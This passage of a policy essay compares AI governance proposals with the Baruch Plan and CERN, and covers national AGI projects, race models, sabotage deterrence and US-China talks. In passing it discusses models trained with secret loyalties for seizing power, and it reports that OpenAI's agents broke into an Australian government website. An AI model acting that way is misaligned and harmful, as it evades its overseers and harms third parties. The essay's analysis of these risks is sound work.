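Many critics blame the American terms. Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

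Gregg Herken's history, *The Winning Weapon*, helps explain why Washington did not offer more. Many officials thought the bomb gave them leverage over Stalin and made up for the armies they were sending home. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test, Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

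Other historians think that Stalin would have refused any terms. David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko describe him as determined to have his own bomb after August 1945 and unwilling to accept foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb. Recollections that late can be unreliable, but this one is consistent with how much Stalin spent on the bomb while his country was in ruins. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the Manhattan Project.

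The problem may also have been too hard for any negotiators to solve. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown American planners where the main Soviet military sites were, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs. Any timetable would also have given one side an advantage. Starting with controls would have exposed the Soviet Union while the United States was still armed, but if disarmament came first, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could verify Soviet compliance.

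Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several obstacles might have been enough to sink the plan, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. The evidence about Stalin is the strongest part of their case. If it is right, fairer American terms would mostly have changed who got the blame. But historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and nobody made Stalin a fairer offer. Nobody tried Bohr's idea of telling Stalin in 1944 that the project existed, either, although this would have revealed little because Stalin's spies had already told him.

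The argument over the veto took up much of the negotiations, but it probably mattered less than either side claimed. The only real punishment for a great power that built bombs illegally was war, and a UN vote could neither make other countries fight nor stop them. Similarly, voting rules in an AI project can settle disputes among members who want to stay, but they cannot stop a powerful member from leaving.

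Governments eventually accepted one part of the plan, international inspection of nuclear plants, but not international ownership. Los Alamos National Laboratory sees the plan's legacy in today's nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA administers.

### What is different about AI

In 1946 Truman could offer to hand over America's nuclear plants because his government owned them. No government was publicly known to be running a frontier AI project when Bostrom wrote in 2025. A president who wanted to put the leading American developers under an international authority would first have to buy them, seize them or persuade their owners. A government that launched a Manhattan Project for AGI would likewise have to take over the existing companies or start years behind them.

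Atomic energy also had no proven commercial value in the 1940s, and few businesses or voters lost anything when governments restricted it. AI already makes money, so a ban on further development would affect investors and customers around the world.

Dangerous uses are also harder to separate from safe ones in AI than in nuclear energy. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers struggled to separate them even for uranium, and CERN's founders later avoided the problem by excluding weapons work. In AI, the same model can fall on both sides. For example, Anthropic's public Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5 are versions of one model. An international authority that owned only the dangerous activities would therefore have to own nearly all frontier training.

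Compliance with an AI agreement would also be difficult to check. Nuclear programmes are easier to detect because they need uranium mines and large enrichment plants, and their tests leave traces that other countries can pick up. Washington learned of the 1949 Soviet test within weeks, after American aircraft collected radioactive particles. Data centres are also large, but from the outside a building full of chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Another difference, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out, is that a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from building more, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful.

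The biggest difference may be that AI is easier to copy. Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union time, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of people before they could test a bomb. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only suitable computers. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, among the largest ever published, would fit on a single hard drive. A junior partner in an AI project would therefore be better placed than Britain was in 1946 if it had its own copy of the weights, at least until the next model came out.

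## Proposals for one national AGI project, and their effect on the race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He predicted that the United States government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private laboratories could not keep their secrets from China, and that officials would not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood what it could do.

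Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than buy them. AI laboratories and cloud companies would work together under contract, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate enormous sums for chips and power. The companies might keep their shareholders, but the government would control the main decisions.

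His argument depends on the size of the American lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could use some of that time for safety work, but with a two-month lead it could hardly pause. Once China saw that it could not win, the United States could offer it the bargain behind the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The plan is therefore to race now and slow down later. It fails if China keeps believing it can win, or if American leaders who have spent years trying to win do not want to stop.

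Five months later, the idea reached Congress in the annual report of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises legislators. The report was published on 19 November 2024 and made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). The commission also called for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act.

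The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is unusually demanding and close to what most people call superintelligence. The commission offered little evidence that China was running a comparable programme, and two years later the public evidence still points to several competing Chinese companies.

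### What Washington has done since

Congress has not created the programme, but its defence bill for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the military consequences of AGI. The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Department of Energy, whose predecessor agencies took over the wartime laboratories, in charge.

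The Genesis Mission, however, directs the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories, and to train models that help researchers with problems such as fusion, new materials and drug development. Officials say they want to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order does not make AGI the goal, take control of any company or provide new money. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all went on building their own frontier models.

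The US Department of Energy's computing capacity is also too small to compete with that of the AI companies. Solstice, which the department has described as its largest AI supercomputer, is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2025, Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The two kinds of chip are not equivalent, but the gap is wide enough that a government AGI project would still have to start with the companies' data centres.

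The mission could still make such a project easier to start, because it gives AI companies and weapons laboratories practice in working together and gives officials a better idea of what the models can do. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, and some of what he predicted has happened, including classified testing and restrictions on the most capable models. But the companies remain rivals, and Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

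### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether merging the West's AGI projects would be a good idea. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but they think the benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation might already have tempered the race and teams inside one project can still compete with each other. Rivals also help safety by looking for flaws in each other's systems, publishing safety research to appear responsible, and building safer products when customers can tell the difference.

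The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. A merged project could pool the companies' compute. Suppose five American developers of equal size combined their chips. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest, then having five times the compute is equivalent to about seventeen months of progress. Epoch AI put the American lead over China at seven months on average, so this would be a substantial addition. The real gain would be smaller, because the companies use much of their compute to serve customers and test ideas, and they could pool it only once.

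Several things could offset that gain. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would mean fewer new ideas. China could merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps faster than the United States. It might also try to slow the Americans down. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a longer lead, a president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause.

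A single national project would have fewer security systems to defend and would get the government's best protection. But it would be a much more attractive target, so foreign agencies would attack it earlier and with more effort. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson infer that merging projects would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the means to keep trying. They also see no reason in principle why the US government could not impose strict security on several companies.

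Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a small group could use such a project to seize power, for example by training models with secret loyalties that nobody outside could detect. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice that something was wrong. Its leaders would also work closely with the president. Formal checks might help, but the project could abandon them later, whereas a company with rivals needs to keep selling to survive.

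They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they consider this very unclear. They also list ways they could be wrong, and at least one has become more likely. Their argument assumes that governments can regulate the race between Western companies reasonably well, but two years later the main American instrument is a voluntary accord under which companies choose their own auditors. If this continues, the case for a merger is stronger, because the realistic alternative is several poorly regulated projects.

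Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and METR then investigated from outside. A secret national project would have fewer outsiders able to do either. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can refuse the government something it wants, and a merger would make refusing much harder.

The answer also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe from misaligned AI is, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was much higher might accept a greater risk of tyranny in exchange for even a modest chance to slow down, provided that the merger made a pause more likely. Some supporters of centralisation argue instead that it will happen anyway, because training is becoming too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns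 more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

They suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests, and would have to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep building models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The second option is closer to a licensing system than to a Manhattan Project, and would leave more people able to object.

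### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show when having fewer competitors makes a race safer. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first.

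Only the winner's safety matters after that. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its AI succeeds and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers this as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of zero doesn't care whose AI succeeds.

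Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5 per cent and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54 per cent, so it benefits from the cut. The other team's chance of winning falls to 40.5 per cent, which gives it a reason to respond.

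The cuts continue until both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would lower a team's chance of winning safely. A team that went down to 0.4 would again finish first 59.5 per cent of the time, but it would win safely only 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it stayed at 0.5. At this equilibrium the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's chance of success has fallen from 50 per cent at the start to 25 per cent.

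With five teams, the equilibrium safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount as before, but the team suffers from its own cut only if it wins, which now happens one time in five. In general, when no team knows anything about capability, the safety level is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1.

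The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the same example, with µ equal to 1 and different levels of knowledge and enmity.

| What the teams know about capability | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

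*Chance of disaster in each case.*

These percentages are useful for comparing scenarios but not as forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or enmity for real laboratories. Having fewer teams makes the race safer throughout this example, which supports a merger. But a national project could also raise enmity, which makes the race more dangerous. Suppose five developers who know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster stays at 67 per cent, so the extra hostility cancels out the whole benefit of having fewer teams.

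Secrecy can also make the race more dangerous. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42 per cent chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities, but 56 per cent if each knows only its own. A team that doesn't know its rival's capabilities takes risks whenever its own position looks weak, even if the rival is far behind. At higher enmity or a higher µ, secrecy can reduce the danger instead, so the model doesn't support a general rule about openness.

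The model does support sharing the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses it to study a promise by every competitor to give away part of an enormous profit. If the winner gives away half, and everyone values the causes that receive it as much as their own success, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. In the example with two ignorant teams, that would remove the risk of disaster entirely. Governments would find such a promise harder to make, because the main prize for a state may be military power, which it cannot easily give away, and no court could force a superpower to pay.

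### Where states do not fit the model

In the model, every pair of competitors is equally hostile. In reality, the United States is less hostile to Britain than to China, and American companies would presumably rather lose to each other than to China. Merging those companies into one national project would therefore end some of the mildest rivalries without ending the most hostile one, between the United States and China.

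Teams' capabilities in the model are also independent of each other and fixed, whereas states can change both their own capabilities and their rivals'. The United States restricts China's supply of chips, and a Chinese agency that stole a set of weights could close most of the gap overnight. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states in which technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard can catch up with or overtake the leader. The leader therefore cannot rely on its lead the way the top team can in the simpler model.

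Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman excluded enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some governments may think this way. Nuclear deterrence already depends on a threat to accept mutual destruction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They might not know how much risk they were taking, because experts disagree about what is safe and officials do not set safety on a scale from 0 to 1, as teams in the model do.

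The model also assumes a single race that ends when somebody wins, whereas real competitors watch each other for years and can slow down together. In the model, knowing who is ahead often makes teams take more risks, but states that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the other side is doing so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that recent work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms finds that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. It also summarises a second new model in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed, which is consistent with the older result about the number of teams.

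The assumption that the loser gets little fits states better than companies. A company that comes second in AI can still earn billions from its customers, but a government may believe that coming second would leave it permanently at its rival's mercy. That belief was wrong in the case of the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the Americans and still became a nuclear power. If it is wrong for AI too, governments will take more risk than their situation justifies.

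### Would a rival attack the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence threatens every other state. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, the disaster may spread beyond its borders. A rival therefore has strong reasons to stop the project before it finishes, rather than only speed up its own, whether or not it trusts the people in charge.

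A rival state could begin by spying, then secretly degrade training runs through hacking. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find by satellite, so a Manhattan Project for AGI could not hide in the desert as Los Alamos did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe states are already in this situation, and to make it more stable they want states to build data centres away from cities, set out how each side would escalate, and allow some inspection.

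Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions give the rival a motive for war. The assumptions also imply that it is reckless to build a system its makers may not control, and that whoever runs the winning project would gain enormous power at home. If the assumptions are false, there is much less reason to race.

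This objection is strong against the commission's recommendation, which openly favored a race. It is weaker against a quieter project whose supporters mainly want better security. But China would see only the concentration of chips, soldiers and researchers, not the supporters' motives, so the difference might not reassure it.

The prediction of sabotage is also open to doubt, because China may not know when an AI project has come close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. An important advance could be a better algorithm that runs in an existing building. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes a similar argument, contrasting the clear danger line in nuclear deterrence with the vague one in AI. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. That is true, but a government acting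 on poor information could attack a project that posed no threat, or wait too long to stop one that did.

Even a well-timed attack might achieve little. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and resume training elsewhere. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and several historians think the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. Sabotage can delay a project, which may be valuable if an intelligence explosion takes only months, but it can also persuade the victim to try harder.

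Both of those targets belonged to countries much weaker than the attacker. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, and decided against it both times. Bombing a data centre in Texas would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil, so threats of that kind are the least credible. Hacking and theft are far more likely, and the United States and China already accuse each other of both. A government running a national project should therefore expect constant covert interference. Open war would be possible mainly if one side became convinced it was about to lose for good.

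### Prisoners or partners

Whether two governments can avoid this depends on what they want most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the paper's model, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety loses ground, and both sides end up at the minimum level of safety. But the formula leaves out accidents that harm both countries, so racing is bound to look sensible.

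Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example of how the size of the risk can turn one kind of game into the other. If both players develop safely, each earns 59 points. A player who develops unsafely against a safe opponent earns 121.6 points but loses everything if there is a disaster.

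If the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent, the unsafe player can expect about 85 points, so there is no reason to play safe. At 60 per cent, that falls to about 49, and a player who trusts the opponent does better by staying safe. Trust is essential because a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4 points, while two unsafe players can expect about 27 each. In this game, both players staying safe becomes a stable outcome once the risk reaches about 52 per cent, and the only stable outcome above about 92 per cent.

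The exact thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the reasoning applies more widely. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous can encourage cooperation more than a promise to be careful, if both governments believe the evidence. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force has stressed the risk of not being first. If Beijing believes that Washington shares this view, it has little reason to expect American restraint, however worried its own scientists may be.

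### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about AI. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first exchange in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Xinhua described it as candid and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they did not agree on the dialogue's name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which keeps the term AI.

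On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

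Those details will decide whether the channel is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. He suggested that they could do so when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government website. If they had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to guess within hours whether it was facing an accident or an American attack. A working channel could help prevent a wrong guess, but a government planning sabotage could also use it to lie.

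Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained which decisions the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance. In 2024 Xi had agreed with Joe Biden on a narrower principle, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but it is so vague that it is hard to say what would break it.

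The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. Neither side's public statements suggest that the talks cover limits on training, shared ownership of AI projects or inspections of data centres.

The competition has continued. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to cover advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement may be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China does not yet meet the condition for Aschenbrenner's bargain,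 which is that the rival has given up hope of catching up.

Officials are preparing the dialogue through the same process as the trade talks, so it is also tied to the wider US-China relationship. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the incident channel could stall before anyone has used it.

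## CERN

Twenty-five states own and fund CERN, a physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France. It has lasted for more than seventy years, and its reputation is good enough that several plans to build AI jointly have borrowed its name. CERN builds accelerators, machines that drive particles almost to the speed of light so that physicists can collide them and study the debris. Reaching higher energies generally takes larger and more expensive machines, and by 1950 no European country was willing to pay for the next one alone.

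### An idea with several parents

In December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, a French official read a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who wanted several countries to share a laboratory. Six months later, the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi made a similar proposal at a conference in Florence held by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He suggested a nuclear physics laboratory for Western Europe with its own cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, according to The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950). UNESCO would help set up the laboratory, and the member countries would pay for it and run it.

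European governments met in Paris in December 1951. According to CERN's *Our History*, they set up a provisional council two months later, which had 18 months to draft a treaty. Hansard (1952) records a minister telling Parliament in October that the British government had not decided whether to take part, although British scientists had already joined the discussions. By February 1953 the government was ready to join if the terms were acceptable. Twelve countries signed the convention on 1 July 1953: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia.

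The Dutch government's treaty series, the Tractatenblad, published the original text of the convention as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953). The convention would take effect once seven countries had ratified it, provided they included Switzerland, the host, and covered at least 75 per cent of the contributions. Because no country had to pay more than 25 per cent, no single country except Switzerland could block the project by refusing to ratify. The convention came into force on 29 September 1954, a little over four years after Rabi's speech.

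According to CERN, it was founded to stop European scientists from leaving for America and to bring the continent together after the war. Both motives were real, but the historian John Krige argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that the laboratory also served American foreign policy. He points out that Rabi spoke with the State Department's authorisation and named West Germany as a possible member, at a time when Allied law still barred Germans from building reactors. The United States wanted to rebuild West Germany as a barrier against communism without reviving German militarism. A shared laboratory would give German physicists good work to do and keep them away from weapons.

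For the same reason, the laboratory could not have a reactor. The French were promoting one, but it would have shut the Germans out (Krige, 2005, *CERN's Early History Revisited*). Rabi also thought reactors would tempt each government to put its own interests, and its private dealings with Washington, ahead of the common project.

The Americans expected scientific benefits too. Harry Truman had just announced his support for developing the hydrogen bomb, and physicists were returning to weapons work. If Europeans did the basic research and published it, Americans could use the results. According to a State Department report that Rabi had helped write, international contacts would also let American scientists discreetly judge what their Soviet colleagues could do. This is good evidence of officials' hopes, but it does not show that CERN ever produced much intelligence.

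Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, thought this account gave Rabi too much credit. He replied in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that Rabi had mostly summed up earlier European efforts, by physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and by the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, and had then withdrawn. Seifert, in an informal and loosely sourced history, likewise gives Amaldi most of the credit for the hard work, because he spent years persuading governments and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible. Europeans had the idea and did the work, and the Americans made it clear that they would not obstruct it, which mattered a great deal after the secrecy laws of 1946.

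France had its own reasons to support a joint physics laboratory. A month before Rabi's speech, its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under common control so that Germany could recover without threatening France. The laboratory fitted the same policy.

### One state, one vote, up to a point

CERN's highest body is its Council. Each member state has one vote and sends two delegates, normally one from the government and one who represents its scientists. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as revised in 1971, a simple majority settles most questions. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the members voting, a new programme requires two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimity.

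Member states' contributions to CERN depend on their national income, averaged over three years. The Council revises the scale every three years and can reduce a poor country's contribution. When members start a new programme, they can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit. Any participant can then veto a change to either. These rules, together with long-term financial plans, let CERN start building machines that take a decade or more to finish. Under the original convention, no member could give notice to leave for the first seven years. Yugoslavia, which was short of money, left at the end of 1961, almost as soon as the rule allowed.

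The Council appoints a director-general for a fixed term by a two-thirds majority and can dismiss the director-general by the same majority. The director-general runs the laboratory and recommends whom to hire. CERN staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

Most of the physicists who use CERN are not on its staff. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while universities and institutes from many countries form collaborations that build the detectors, choose their own leaders and analyse the data. The largest collaborations have thousands of members. Although governments decide which accelerators to pay for, this arrangement gives them little say in what scientists look for.

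The convention also requires that CERN "have no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results be "published or otherwise made generally available". However, no member has to share its own information if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

In practice, members' financial contributions have mattered more than their votes. In 1994 CERN asked its 19 members to approve the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel. Germany and Britain refused that June. They wanted France and Switzerland, which gain most from hosting the laboratory, to pay extra, and Hansard (1994) records a British minister defending the delay. The programme needed 13 of the 19 votes, so two countries could not have blocked it. But Germany alone paid more than a fifth of the budget, so the other members kept the Council session formally open for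 months rather than outvote it.

The Council approved the LHC in December, on terms that Europhysics News (1995) summarised. France and Switzerland would contribute about 200 million Swiss francs extra. Contributions would not rise with inflation for three years, and would then rise by only 1 per cent a year. Germany kept a discount it had received after reunification. Each state still had one vote, but future financial decisions would need a double majority, so a simple count of states would no longer settle them. This moved CERN some way towards the weighted voting that Forethought proposes for AI.

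### What the members got

The first accelerator started in 1957, less than three years after the convention took effect. The much larger Proton Synchrotron followed in November 1959 and was briefly the most powerful accelerator in the world. American openness helped CERN's designers build it. When they visited Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York in 1952, physicists there told them about a new way of focusing the beam with magnets. The designers took the risk of using it in the Proton Synchrotron, which reached more than twice the energy that the convention had called for.

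During the 1960s Brookhaven, which had a similar accelerator, made several of the most important discoveries while CERN's physicists were still learning how to use theirs. CERN caught up in the 1970s. In 1983 it discovered the W and Z particles, which carry one of the basic forces of nature, and two of its physicists won the Nobel Prize the following year.

The LHC was much slower. When it was approved, CERN planned to build it in two stages, with a weaker machine in 2004 and the full one in 2008, or to finish it all by 2004 if countries outside CERN paid enough. Outside contributions included $531 million from the United States, but in 1996 Germany announced that it needed to cut its own contribution. The other members refused to make an exception for Germany, Physics Today (1997) reported, and everyone's payments fell. CERN still went ahead with a single stage and borrowed to cover part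 of the cost.

Protons first circulated in the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault wrecked dozens of magnets, delaying the first collisions until November 2009, almost fifteen years after the project's approval and about five years after the original target. The estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, according to the historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb. Physics World puts the eventual total above $10 billion, which presumably includes detectors and other costs that the lower figure leaves out.

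In July 2012 two collaborations at the LHC announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964 to explain why other elementary particles have mass. CERN had promised its members this discovery when it asked them to fund the LHC.

CERN's most useful invention, the World Wide Web, was unplanned. Its experiments involved physicists in dozens of countries whose computers stored information in incompatible ways. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer on the staff, proposed a system of linked documents to solve this problem. CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993, and companies elsewhere, most of them American, later made fortunes from the web.

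### The machine Congress cancelled

While CERN was planning the LHC, the United States was building a larger machine. American physicists wanted to regain the lead after CERN's discoveries of 1983, and Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider in 1987. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel in Texas.

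| | Super Collider | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | The US government, with help from Texas | CERN's members, with help from other countries |
| Tunnel | New, 84 km round | 27 km round, left by an earlier CERN machine |
| Planned collision energy (trillion electronvolts) | 40 | 14 |
| Early cost estimate | $4.4 billion (1987) | 2.8 billion Swiss francs (1996) |
| Later cost estimate | $11 billion (1993) | More than 4.3 billion Swiss francs (2009) |
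| Result | Cancelled | Working since 2009 |

CERN's treaty may have protected it from the kind of cancellation that ended the American Super Collider in 1993. A member government that lost patience with CERN could at most withdraw its own share of the funding. An American project needs money from Congress every year, which gives its opponents an annual chance to cancel it. In 1993 Congress wanted to cut the deficit, the Cold War had ended, and project officials struggled to explain to a House committee why they had no proper system for tracking costs. Auditors had published a report titled "Super Collider is Over Budget and Behind Schedule", as the American Institute of Physics noted at the time.

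Some governments did lose patience. The physicist who later led the LHC's approval recalls in AIP's *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* that Britain held an inquiry in 1984 into whether to leave CERN, and decided to stay but push for lower costs. A few years later Britain came close to leaving again. The treaty made it easier for governments to squeeze CERN's funding than to cancel it.

The LHC was also a much easier project. CERN already had the tunnel, the smaller accelerators that feed protons into it, and an experienced staff, and one engineer-physicist, Lyn Evans, managed construction from start to finish. The Super Collider's managers had to create a laboratory from nothing. The LHC's cost estimate rose by a little over half, while the Super Collider's more than doubled. Any government would probably find an overrun that large hard to accept, and American laboratories had already built several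 large accelerators on annual budgets. The treaty probably helped the LHC survive a moderate overrun, but it is much less clear that a similar treaty would have saved the Super Collider.

The two models differed most in their foreign funding. Washington planned the Super Collider as an American machine and looked for partners only when the price rose. It found almost none, which was one reason the project was cancelled, according to *International collaboration in science and technology* (1999), a lecture on CERN's experience. Foreign governments had little reason to rescue a project whose design, site and purpose the United States had already chosen. A national AI project that invited allies to join only after its costs rose could get a similar response. Physics Today's *A bridge too far* concludes that the Super Collider was too expensive for one country to lead, however rich.

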